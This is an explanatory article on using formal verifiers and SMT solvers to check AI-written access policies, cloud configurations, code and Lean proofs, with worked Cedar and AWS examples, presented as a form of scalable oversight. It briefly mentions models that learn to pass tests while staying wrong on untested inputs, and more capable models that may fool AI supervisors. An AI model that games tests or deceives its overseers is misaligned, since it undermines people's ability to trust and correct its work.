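# Formal verifiers as overseers of AI-written policies, configurations and code

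## What a verifier checks, and what a human reviewer checks

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program, or a rule that a program enforces, has a stated property for every input it could receive. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether the property holds. The technique is decades old but remains niche because it takes much more human labor than programming does (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025, *A Benchmark for Vericoding*). AI models can now write much of the proof. They also make verification more useful, because they produce code, access rules and cloud configurations faster than people can review them.

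When a model drafts a rule about who may open a file, or which network ports a server accepts, someone has to decide whether to put the rule into service. Usually a colleague reads it first. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined how code review had changed in more than 2,000 open-source repositories connected with AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Comments are a rough proxy for attention, since a reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to remark on, but a drop this large at least suggests less careful reading.

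### From intent to deployment

Five steps lead from what people want to a running system:

1. **Intent**: what the people responsible want, before anyone has written it down formally.
2. **Specification**: a precise, machine-readable statement of what the finished text must or must not do.
3. **Artifact**: the policy, configuration, contract or program that the AI wrote.
4. **Check**: a comparison of the artifact with what it ought to be.
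5. **Deployment**: the artifact goes into service and acts on real requests, data or money.

A human reviewer often works without a specification and compares the artifact with their own understanding of the intent. This is slow and fallible, but it can catch problems nobody thought to write down, such as a new rule that would lock out the night shift. A verifier only compares the artifact with the specification and has no access to the intent.

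A verifier checks an artifact against a specification, so the usefulness of its verdict depends on how well the specification captures what the people responsible want. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses "intent gap" to mean the difference between informal requirements and what a program does. A verifier can close only part of this gap. The specification gap, which is the difference between the specification and the intent, remains, so an artifact can pass the check and still not do what people want. The check also doesn't cover deployment, so a proof about one file doesn't help if the server loads a different one.

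### Testing and proof

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which announces a verifier for the Common Expression Language (a small language for writing conditions, such as which workloads a cluster of servers admits), contains an example short enough to check by hand. The original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

`(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)`

An AI agent tidies it into this:

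`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

AND binds more tightly than OR, so the new rule allows port 80 in production and port 443 everywhere.

A tester might try ports 80, 443 and 22 in production, and port 80 outside it. Both rules give the same answer in all four tests. Port numbers run from 0 to 65,535, so with two environments there are 131,072 possible inputs, and the rules disagree on exactly one of them. A computer could test them all, but it could never finish if the input included a user name or a file path. An old complaint about testing is that it can show the presence of bugs but hardly ever their absence. This matters more for AI-written text, because a model that has learned to pass tests can still be wrong on inputs the tests leave out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give that as their reason for training models against a verifier instead, in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL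 for Provably Correct Code*.

A verifier covers all the inputs without listing them. It translates the two rules into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Here, the solver searches for values of `is_prod` and `port` that make the two rules disagree. Two cases cover all 131,072 inputs. If `is_prod` is true, both rules reduce to "the port is 80 or 443", so they agree. If `is_prod` is false, the original rule is false for every port, while the new one reduces to "the port is 443", so they disagree at port 443 outside production.

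That pair of values is a counterexample, a concrete input on which the artifact breaks the specification. Here the specification is that the new rule behaves exactly like the old one. Once the agent groups the two ports in parentheses, the solver proves that no such values exist, so the new rule meets the specification. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same procedure for Cedar, an access-policy language from Amazon Web Services. The solver looks for a request that one set of policies allows and the other does not, and if it proves that none exists, the two sets are equivalent.

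A proof about "every input" applies to a defined set of inputs. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model writes Cedar policies with guidance from a verifier, and a schema defines that set by declaring the kinds of user, action and resource that exist. The proof covers every request the schema permits, and no others.

A verifier can return three answers: proved, refuted or unknown. Google's tool labels them Verified, Violated and Inconclusive, and uses Inconclusive when a possible fault depends on a custom function whose meaning the tool doesn't have. A refutation is often the most useful answer for a person, because a counterexample takes seconds to read. In another of Google's examples, an engineer assumes that every request arrives either on a port up to 80 or on one above 1024, and the tool returns port 81. Someone still has to decide whether the assumption was wrong or such requests should never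 arrive. A deployment pipeline has to treat an unknown as a failure to prove, because if it lets unknowns through, it no longer guarantees that what it deploys has been proved.

A verdict of "proved" can replace reading only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts an artifact that breaks the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A verifier is complete if it accepts every artifact that meets the specification, and so raises no false alarms. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a false alarm arises. Suppose a condition holds only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar forbids such circles, so the condition can never hold. But if the translation into logic omits that rule, the solver will construct the circle and report a counterexample that no real system could produce.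 Google's announcement promises that every violation its tool reports is real. That promise covers false alarms, but anyone who means to deploy text that nobody has read first needs a promise of soundness.

### Why some languages always get an answer

No verifier can settle every question about every program. In the best-known case, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether a program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own text, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

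The same difficulty applies to other properties, such as whether a program opens port 443. If we take a program that never touches the port and add a final line that opens it, the new program opens the port if and only if the original finishes. A verifier that could always decide whether programs open port 443 could therefore also decide whether they stop. Logicians call a question decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right yes or no. For programs in general, most interesting questions about behavior are undecidable, so a sound verifier must sometimes answer "unknown", reject a good program or fail to finish.

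A verifier can still prove properties of a particular program, though it may need help. The difficulty is usually with loops, because a loop can run any number of times and the solver cannot step through every pass. Ma and colleagues give the example of a short routine that searches a list from the start for a value and returns its position. The specification requires, among other things, that no earlier element equals the value. Whoever writes the program, human or AI, adds a loop invariant, which is a fact that holds before every pass. Here the invariant is that no element examined so far equals the value. The verifier then splits the task into proof obligations, the separate logical statements it must prove before it accepts the program. The invariant must hold at the start, which is trivial because the routine has examined nothing yet. Each further pass must preserve it. When the routine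 returns, the invariant must imply what the specification requires. Each of these statements is finite, and a solver can often prove it.

Designers of policy languages instead give up some expressive power. Cedar policies have no general loops, so every evaluation ends. They also have no side effects, so a policy cannot remember earlier requests, and a decision depends only on the current request and the data that come with it. Cedar therefore cannot enforce a limit of three downloads a day by itself. The application has to keep the count and pass it in, and the verifier does not check whether the count is correct.

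Cutler and colleagues explain that, even with the restricted language, ruling out circular teams with a formula that begins "for every team" would make the problem undecidable again, causing "timeouts or unknown results". Their translation therefore states the constraint only for the finitely many users, teams and resources that a given policy can refer to. They proved on paper that the result is sound, complete and decidable. On three example applications, checking whether a rewritten set of policies still allowed the same requests took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The examples were small, but a delay of that order would fit into an automated pipeline that runs on every change.

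### Supervising work that nobody can read

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of how people can supervise AI output that is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to Amodei and colleagues, who asked in 2016 how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. They also quote a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of AI advisers that watch conversations for manipulation, includes both the volume and the complexity of output in the problem. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand.

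Many proposals for overseeing AI use more AI. For example, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, or one model learns to criticize another's code. These schemes rely on the supervisor's judgment, which a more capable model may fool. A sound verifier's verdict does not depend on judgment, or on how capable or honest the author was, but it requires a formal specification, which debate between models does not.

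Mathematics has pushed this kind of checking furthest. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. It fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. No paper came with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

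The statement is one line long and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces it from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In this form, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

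A day after the release, the two communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to the communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, also accepted the proof. They worked from an inert export so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A version of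 about 76,000 lines that appeared on November 25 also passed.

So people read the one-line statement while machines read the 17 million lines. People must read the statement carefully, because Lean can accept one that doesn't mean what was intended. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, yet it compiles. This mistake would surface because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would not. Some statements also require much more reading. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked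 the hardest of them.

### Code that arrives with its proof

Computer scientists tried the same division of labor on software in the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the machine, to run code from untrusted sources. In their method, proof-carrying code, the kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and whoever supplies the code must attach a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel computes from the code a logical statement that must be true for the code to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes that statement. Tampering can't get unsafe code past this check. Altered code usually yields a different statement, which the old proof doesn't establish, and if someone alters the code and proof together so that they still match, the code still obeys the policy.

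The two researchers tried this on four packet filters, small routines that select the network traffic an application should receive. The filters were 8 to 47 instructions long. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward, which rules out loops. Finding a proof took roughly 5 to 10 seconds when the prover worked without human help, and checking one took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The proof checker was about five pages of C.

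That difference in effort makes the scheme attractive for code from untrusted authors. The prover can be huge, slow or hostile, because the kernel never relies on it. The kernel does rely on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to be trustworthy: the checker, the procedure that derives the statement from the code, and the policy. A digital signature, the more familiar safeguard, shows only where code came from, and a reputable firm can sign a dangerous program.

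The policy covered memory and termination but not which packets a filter should keep, so a filter that discarded every packet its owner wanted could still have carried a valid proof.

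## Access control: turning a policy into a formula

Any application with more than one user has to decide who may do what. Programmers have often written these decisions into the application's code as nested conditions, where it is easy to drop a "not" or misplace a bracket. According to Cutler and colleagues, such mistakes accounted for four of the top 25 security weaknesses in 2023. Programmers can instead move the rules into separate policies, which the application consults through a single call. People can then read and change the rules without touching the rest of the code, and a verifier can check them without analyzing the whole application.

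### How Cedar decides a request

Each Cedar request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action (what they want to do) and a resource (what they want to do it to). It also includes a context with other facts about the request, such as the time or the network address it came from. The application supplies any stored data that the rules refer to. In TinyTodo, the to-do-list application that Cutler and colleagues use as their example, each list has an owner, a team of readers and a team of editors. The schema declares types such as users, teams and lists, and limits how they can combine in a request. For example, it allows a user to ask to read a list, but not the reverse.

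A policy is a set of rules that each permit or forbid requests. A rule specifies the principals, actions and resources it covers. It can add a `when` condition, which must be true for the rule to apply, or an `unless` condition, which must be false. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it. The order of the rules makes no difference. One TinyTodo rule permits every user to create a list, and another forbids interns from doing so. When Aaron, an intern, tries to create a list, both rules apply and Cedar denies the request.

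A rule can also fail to evaluate, for example when it reads a field that a record doesn't have. *How We Built Cedar* explains that Cedar then ignores the rule. Ignoring a permit rule is safe because the rule then grants nothing, but ignoring a forbid rule may let through a request that it should have blocked. Cedar's validator catches most of these faults in advance by checking every rule against the schema. It rejects a rule that reads an optional field without first testing whether the field exists.

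### Permit sets

The permit set of a policy is the set of requests it allows. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026), which trains models to write Cedar policies, counts the stored data as part of each request. The same person making the same payment can therefore be two different requests, one where the company's records list that person as a manager and one where the records do not.

Cedar's decision procedure translates directly into a formula for this set. If the permit rules are *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, and the forbid rules are *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, the policy allows exactly the requests that satisfy:

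(*p₁* OR *p₂* OR …) AND NOT (*f₁* OR *f₂* OR …)

If no permit rule applies, the first bracket is false and so is the whole formula. If any forbid rule applies, the second bracket is true and the NOT makes the whole formula false. A rule that fails to evaluate counts as not applying.

Comparing two policies means comparing the sets of requests they allow. To check whether policy A's set lies inside policy B's, the solver searches for a request that satisfies "A AND NOT B". If it proves that there is none, A allows nothing that B denies. If it finds one, that request is a counterexample.

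A second search, for "B AND NOT A", completes the comparison. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announces an open-source tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for such comparisons, lists four possible results. The new policy is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other denies.

### A payment policy, worked through

Zhou and colleagues give an example with a mistake that is easy to make. A company wants finance managers, and nobody else, to issue payments. They may do so only in business hours, and only for approved invoices, unless the request comes from the office network. The exception for the office network lifts the approval requirement but not the other two. In slightly simplified Cedar, a correct policy needs one rule:

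```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
  principal.isManager && context.inHours &&
  (resource.invoiceApproved || context.onNetwork)
};
```

An author who works through the requirement a sentence at a time might write the exception as a rule of its own:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.isManager && context.inHours &&
       resource.invoiceApproved };

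permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.isManager && context.onNetwork };
```

Both versions are valid Cedar, and the second reads much like the English. But each permit rule grants access on its own, so a condition in one doesn't restrict another. The separate rule has no business-hours condition, so a manager on the office network can issue payments at midnight.

Write M for "the principal is a finance manager", H for "in business hours", A for "the invoice is approved" and N for "on the office network". The correct policy is M AND H AND (A OR N). The faulty one is (M AND H AND A) OR (M AND N). Real requests also carry details such as the invoice's amount and cost center, but only these four facts affect the decision, so there are 16 cases to consider. Both policies deny all eight in which the principal is not a manager. The other eight are:

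| In hours (H) | Approved (A) | Office network (N) | Correct policy | Faulty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | allow | allow |
| yes | no | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes | deny | **allow** |
| no | yes | no | deny | deny |
| no | no | yes | deny | **allow** |
| no | no | no | deny | deny |

The correct policy allows 3 of the 16 requests and the faulty one allows 5.

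A solver can find the two extra requests without the table. It searches for values that make the faulty formula true and the correct one false. These values can't satisfy the faulty policy's first rule, because any request that satisfies M AND H AND A also satisfies the correct formula. They must therefore satisfy the second rule, so M and N are true. With N true, "A OR N" is true, so the correct formula can be false only if H is false. A can take either value, so the counterexamples are two requests from a manager on the office network outside business hours, one with an approved invoice and one with an unapproved invoice.

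The search in the other direction finds no request that the correct policy allows and the faulty one denies. Every request that the correct policy allows has M and H true, along with A or N. If A is true, the faulty policy's first rule allows the request, and if N is true, the second rule does. Together, the two searches show that the faulty policy is more permissive.

One repair keeps both permit rules and adds a third rule that forbids every payment outside business hours. The formula becomes ((M AND H AND A) OR (M AND N)) AND H, which simplifies to M AND H AND (A OR N), the correct policy's formula. The two texts look quite different, but a solver can prove that they have the same permit set.

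### Zelkova and Amazon's own policies

AWS was already running this kind of comparison on a large scale in 2018, using a tool called Zelkova that Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova analyzes the policies that control access to customers' files, message queues and other resources in Amazon's cloud. Like Cedar, the language of these policies denies access by default, and a statement that denies access overrides any that allow it.

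The first example concerns a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X allows. The reverse is false, because Y's exception applies only to students and "everybody" includes people outside the university, so Y would let a stranger read the answers.

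Resource names in this language can contain wildcards, which makes the comparison harder. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but most policies are easy in practice. Zelkova solved 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

The rare hard cases can be easy for a person. Backes and colleagues ask whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each star stands for any run of characters. None does, because the first pattern is the second with the added requirement that a *b* come right after the *a*. Two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed to answer. AWS therefore built a third solver for such patterns, and Zelkova runs all three in parallel and takes the first answer. Zelkova returns "unknown" if none finishes in time or if a policy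 contains something it can't translate.

Zelkova has a more basic limit because a decision in Amazon's cloud often depends on several policies at once. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one customer's account and a store of photos in another's. Ace's own policy allows access to the photos, but AWS denies the request if the store has no policy. If the store's policy grants access to Ace's account, without naming Ace, AWS allows the request because the account can pass its access on to its members.

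But in both cases, checking each policy separately for Ace returns yes for Ace's own policy and no for the store's, so no rule for combining the two answers could be right both times. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how permissions pass from accounts to their members. It queries Zelkova twice about the store's policy, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account.

Amazon uses this newer tool internally, sending it about two million requests a week. One team uses it to find everyone who can access highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. Another uses it before changing organization-wide limits, to confirm that the change opens no forbidden access and removes no permission that an application needs.

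### Generic faults

Some faults, such as public access, are suspicious in almost any policy, so a tool can search for them without being told what the policy is for. D'Antoni (2024) explains in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* that AWS wanted a definition of "public" that required no extra information from the customer. Its check extracts the accounts, networks and users that a policy trusts, and treats the policy as public if it also gives access to anyone outside that small set.

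Backes and colleagues give an example of a policy that is public but doesn't look it. The policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if all values of the message's source equal one named source. A request with no source has no values to compare, so the condition is true, and anyone can write to the queue by omitting the source. Zelkova's built-in check correctly marks this policy as open to the world, and marks a nearly identical one, without the "all values" wording, as closed.

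Cedar Analysis searches for other faults of this kind. It reports any permit rule that has no effect because another permit already allows everything it covers, that has contradictory conditions, or that a forbid rule blocks completely. It also reports any type of request that the policy always denies.

These checks now run on rules written by AI. AWS released AgentCore Policy for general use in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It controls which tools an AI agent may use. When a policy is in place, a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every tool call the policy doesn't allow. An administrator describes the limits in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar.

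AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how AgentCore then checks the draft policy. The service builds a schema from the tool descriptions and validates the draft against it, which catches references to tools or parameters that don't exist. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. One of AWS's examples permits refunds if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". Another permits bulk discounts if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.

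When the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, the service analyzes them together. Suppose one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule is reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund the first was meant to permit. The service refuses to attach such a set and returns a description of the fault. Customers can turn this off, but AWS offers only two settings, which are to fail on any finding or to ignore all findings.

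The faulty payment policy passes all of these checks. Neither of its permit rules makes the other redundant, because only the first allows an approved payment made in business hours from outside the office, and only the second allows a payment at midnight. Each rule's conditions can hold, so neither rule is impossible. The policy has no forbid rule that could conflict with them, and it neither allows everything nor denies everything. The correct policy also passes every check, so the results don't distinguish the two.

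Generic checks know nothing about the company, so they can't catch a coherent policy that is wrong for it. Another company might sensibly allow payments at midnight from the office, and a tool that reported this permission as a fault would be wrong there. Generic checks are good at catching slips in translation, such as "and" for "or", when the slip leaves a rule with no effect or no limits.

### Differences from the old policy

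If a policy is already in use, the tool can compare the new version with it. The old policy serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. AWS offers this comparison in IAM Access Analyzer, a service that checks policies in Amazon's own language. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how the service tests whether an edited policy grants any access that the existing version does not. In an AWS demonstration, the check fails when the new policy lists the same actions as the old one but omits a condition.

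Companies can build the check into their deployment process. Policies that pass can be deployed automatically, and developers review the rest first (AWS, 2024). People then need to read only the changes that might grant new access.

Comparison is most useful when the permit set should not change. AWS's example for Cedar Analysis is a photo-sharing application. The original rule lets users view their own photos and any PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. A developer splits it into three rules for readability: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive. The forbid rule overrides both permits, so owners can no longer view their private photos. Moving the restriction into an `unless` condition on the image rule makes the two versions equivalent.

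A forbid rule causes the fault here, although one fixed the fault in the payment example. The company wanted its limit on hours to apply to every payment, including those under the exception, while the photo application's limit on private files should not apply to owners. Both policies are valid Cedar, so we can tell which behavior is right only from the intent or from an old policy that reflects it.

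A small edit can also loosen a policy while appearing to tighten it. In AWS's article on AgentCore, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition to the exception, limiting it to orders of more than 200 items. Extra conditions usually make a rule stricter, but this one narrows the exception, so the rule permits more. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The comparison shows that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

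The verdict is less helpful when a change is supposed to alter permissions. Suppose the company's old policy allowed managers to pay approved invoices in business hours, with no exception for the office network. It allowed 2 of the 16 requests that the four facts can describe. The correct new policy adds one, an unapproved invoice paid from the office network in business hours. The faulty policy adds that request and the two outside business hours. The verdict for both new policies is "more permissive", so a check for new access would reject the correct one along with the faulty one.

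A counterexample may not settle the matter either, because the solver needs to return only one. For the faulty policy, it might return the request that the company meant to add. A reviewer who approved the change because that request was intended would also approve the two payments at midnight. The reviewer could exclude the intended exception and ask the solver for any other new request, but someone would first have to write the exception down precisely.

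Suppose the company had already been using the correct policy, and an AI agent had split it into two rules only to make it easier to read. The same comparison would have caught the fault immediately, because any counterexample would have been an error. Google's verifier for the Common Expression Language made this kind of comparison on the rewritten port rule. The verifier searches nested data, such as lists within lists, only to a depth the user can set.

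### Stated properties

Users can also specify a property that the policy must keep however else it changes. Zelkova accepts such properties as policies in the same language, so users don't have to learn another one. In Backes and colleagues' university example, the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. The administrator writes a policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. Zelkova then checks whether this policy permits every request that the real policy permits. If the administrator's policy didn't allow every other action, the check would reject a real policy for allowing uploads, which the property doesn't concern.

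A bound of this kind is a ceiling, the largest set of requests a policy may allow. A verifier can also check a policy against a floor, a set of requests it must allow. It then tests whether the policy allows every request in the floor. For example, Amazon's threat-detection service uses Zelkova to confirm that a new customer's policy grants the permissions the service needs.

Google's verifier lets users state a property as assumptions and assertions. The solver looks for an input on which every assumption holds and an assertion fails. In Google's example, a policy decides whether to admit workloads to a cluster of servers. It first admits any privileged workload bound for production. It then admits any workload whose requester is an administrator or has approval, and refuses the rest. The property assumes that the requester has no approval and isn't an administrator, and asserts that the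 policy refuses the workload. The solver returns a privileged production workload from a requester with no approval and no group memberships. The policy admits this workload under its first condition, before checking for approval.

A suitable property for the payment policy is that nobody can issue a payment outside business hours. The solver searches for a request that the policy allows and for which H is false. The correct formula requires H, so no such request exists. The faulty one allows any request with M and N true, so the solver can find one with H false. Zhou and colleagues include this property among their checks for the example, and the faulty policy fails it. When they ran their verifier on a policy that broke the property, it returned a request from a finance manager on the corporate network, with the business-hours field set to false.

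The property is much shorter than the full requirement, and whoever writes it doesn't need to work out how the exception interacts with the other conditions. But someone has to think of the property. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* observes that few customers have the skills to specify security properties formally, and describes how Access Analyzer instead derives properties from a customer's existing policies so that the customer can identify the ones they intended. Recognizing a property is easier than writing one, but a person still has to decide what is intended.

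Many different policies can also satisfy a single property. Four yes/no facts give 16 possible requests, and a policy can allow or deny each one, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible permit sets. The rule about business hours determines the result for the eight requests outside those hours but not for the other eight, so 256 permit sets satisfy it. Only one of them is correct. The others include one that lets every employee pay any invoice during business hours and one that allows no payments at all. Ruling these out requires further properties, including some about what the policy must allow.

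## From written requirements to a checked policy

*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a dilemma in using language models to write policies. An organization with a complete formal specification, one that rules out every permit set except the intended one, hardly needs a model, because an ordinary compiler could write the policy from it. If the organization has only written requirements, it needs a model or a human expert to interpret them, but it often has nothing formal against which to check the interpretation.

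The three researchers acknowledge that these are extremes. Partial specifications, such as the ban on payments outside business hours, fall between them, but completing one still requires interpreting prose.

Vatsa and colleagues also measured how often a policy kept its meaning when translated into English and back. They took 580 policies in Amazon's policy language, 41 from user forums and the rest variations on those, and asked a model to explain each one fully enough for someone else to rebuild it. The same model then wrote a policy from the explanation, without seeing the original, and a solver compared the two. Grok 3, the best of the models that reason before answering, recovered an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time. The best model without such reasoning did so 45.8% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the task was also easier than working from real requirements,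 because each explanation started from an exact policy and the model was told to make it complete. *AutoCedar* cites a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common complaint.

### Building floors and ceilings from sentences

AutoCedar, which the same group at the Stevens Institute of Technology released in July 2026, tries to resolve the dilemma by building the specification first, from pieces small enough to review one at a time. A language model proposes each piece, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects it. A model writes the policy only after this review.

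In the paper's example, a musician shares a new album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release. The app should deny everything else.

The process starts with the schema, because later rules can use only the types and attributes it declares. A model could record each user's role as text, such as "band member", but a rule that checks for this text would let a member of any band download the album. In the published run, Claude Haiku 5.5 instead linked each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members. A rule can then check whether the user belongs to this album's band. No later check could have caught the mistake in the text version, so a reviewer has to catch that kind of mistake in the schema.

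Next, the model draws up an intent map, which records the requests that each sentence affects. Under one requirement, the producer may "also" download tracks. This could add a second way to download, or it could add a condition to the first, so that only a band member who is also the producer may download. The map records the first reading, and it records the embargo as a restriction on every way to download. It also records whether the listed ways are the only ones. The musician's document states that they are. When a document leaves this open, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

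The model then writes each requirement as a condition in Cedar. Automatic checks reject a condition if no request can meet it, if every request meets it, or if it can cause an error. A condition that passes these checks can still be wrong, so the reviewer sees it in plain English next to the sentence it came from.

From the approved map and conditions, AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings by fixed rules. Write B for "the user belongs to the album's band", P for "the user is the producer" and E for "the track is under embargo". Each way to download gives a floor that combines its own condition with the restriction:

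- B AND NOT E
- P AND NOT E

If the list of ways is complete, the ceiling is the two floors joined by OR, which simplifies to (B OR P) AND NOT E. To pass, a policy must then permit exactly the downloads that satisfy this formula.

If the list is open, the only ceiling is the restriction, NOT E. Of the eight combinations of B, P and E, the floors require the policy to allow three, and the ceiling requires it to deny four. The remaining case is a request for an unembargoed track from somebody who is neither in the band nor the producer. A policy can pass whether it allows or denies this request. The reviewer's answer about whether the list is complete therefore determines whether a policy that gives the album to strangers can pass.

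The floors and ceilings make up a verification plan, which serves as the specification. A plan can be as exact as the complete specification in the dilemma. For the payment policy, Zhou and colleagues give a plan whose two floors and two ceilings rule out all but one of the 65,536 possible permit sets.

An exact plan can still be wrong, and the album example probably contains a mistake. The approved condition for the producer is `principal.isProducer`, a yes-or-no attribute of the user with no link to the album. Somebody who produced a different record could download this one. The requirement doesn't exclude that, but few musicians would want it. The paper uses this condition to show how AutoCedar handles a correction. If the reviewer later decides that the sentence covers only this album's producer, AutoCedar withdraws approval of that condition and leaves the others unchanged. The model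 then proposes a new condition and the schema attribute it needs, and AutoCedar recalculates the plan.

### Counterexamples and repair

Once the plan is fixed, the model writes a candidate policy from the schema and a plain-English summary of the floors and ceilings. The verifier then checks the candidate against each floor and ceiling. When a check fails, the model receives a message that identifies the check and usually includes a counterexample. The message also says whether to tighten the policy, because it allows something outside a ceiling, or loosen it, because it denies something inside a floor. The model has 20 attempts by default and cannot alter the plan.

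The first candidate for the album passed every check. To demonstrate a failure, the researchers deleted its rule about embargoes, and the verifier returned a request in which a producer from outside the band downloads an embargoed track. A real failure occurred with the requirements for CyberChair, a system for managing academic conferences. The first candidate stopped a reviewer from reading a review they had submitted. After an instruction to loosen the policy, the model produced a second candidate that passed all 79 checks.

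Computer scientists call this kind of loop counterexample-guided synthesis. In its classical form, a program searches systematically for candidates, and each counterexample permanently rules some out. A language model, by contrast, may repeat an old mistake. AutoCedar therefore checks every candidate against the whole plan and alerts the model when it is repeating earlier mistakes.

The paper also introduces CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks for testing this search separately. Each task supplies a schema and a finished plan. The researchers made 79 tasks by changing one of eight official Cedar examples, and wrote the other 142 by hand to cover cases such as delegation and emergency access. GPT-5.5 on a low setting and Claude Haiku 4.5 both found a passing policy for every task, in fewer than three attempts on average and for less than five cents a task.

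On 100 of these tasks, the researchers varied what GPT-5.5 received:

| Information given to the model | Tasks passed | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Schema and plan, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the verifier's own messages | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's repair messages | 100 | 0.00 |

Showing the model the plan did not raise the number of passes, although the failures came much closer to passing. The verifier's own messages were enough for most of the remaining tasks. AutoCedar's more explicit instructions account for the last six, a small sample for judging their value.

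When AutoCedar has calculated the plan itself, this search isn't needed to produce a passing policy. A short program could produce one by joining the floors, each of which is already a valid Cedar permit rule. Together, the floors allow everything they are supposed to, and the rules for calculating ceilings guarantee that they stay within every ceiling. The paper acknowledges this, and Vatsa and colleagues' argument about complete specifications predicts it. The search matters for plans from elsewhere, including CedarBench's, which may require a policy to allow at least one request from some set without specifying which one. The floors may not allow any request in that set.

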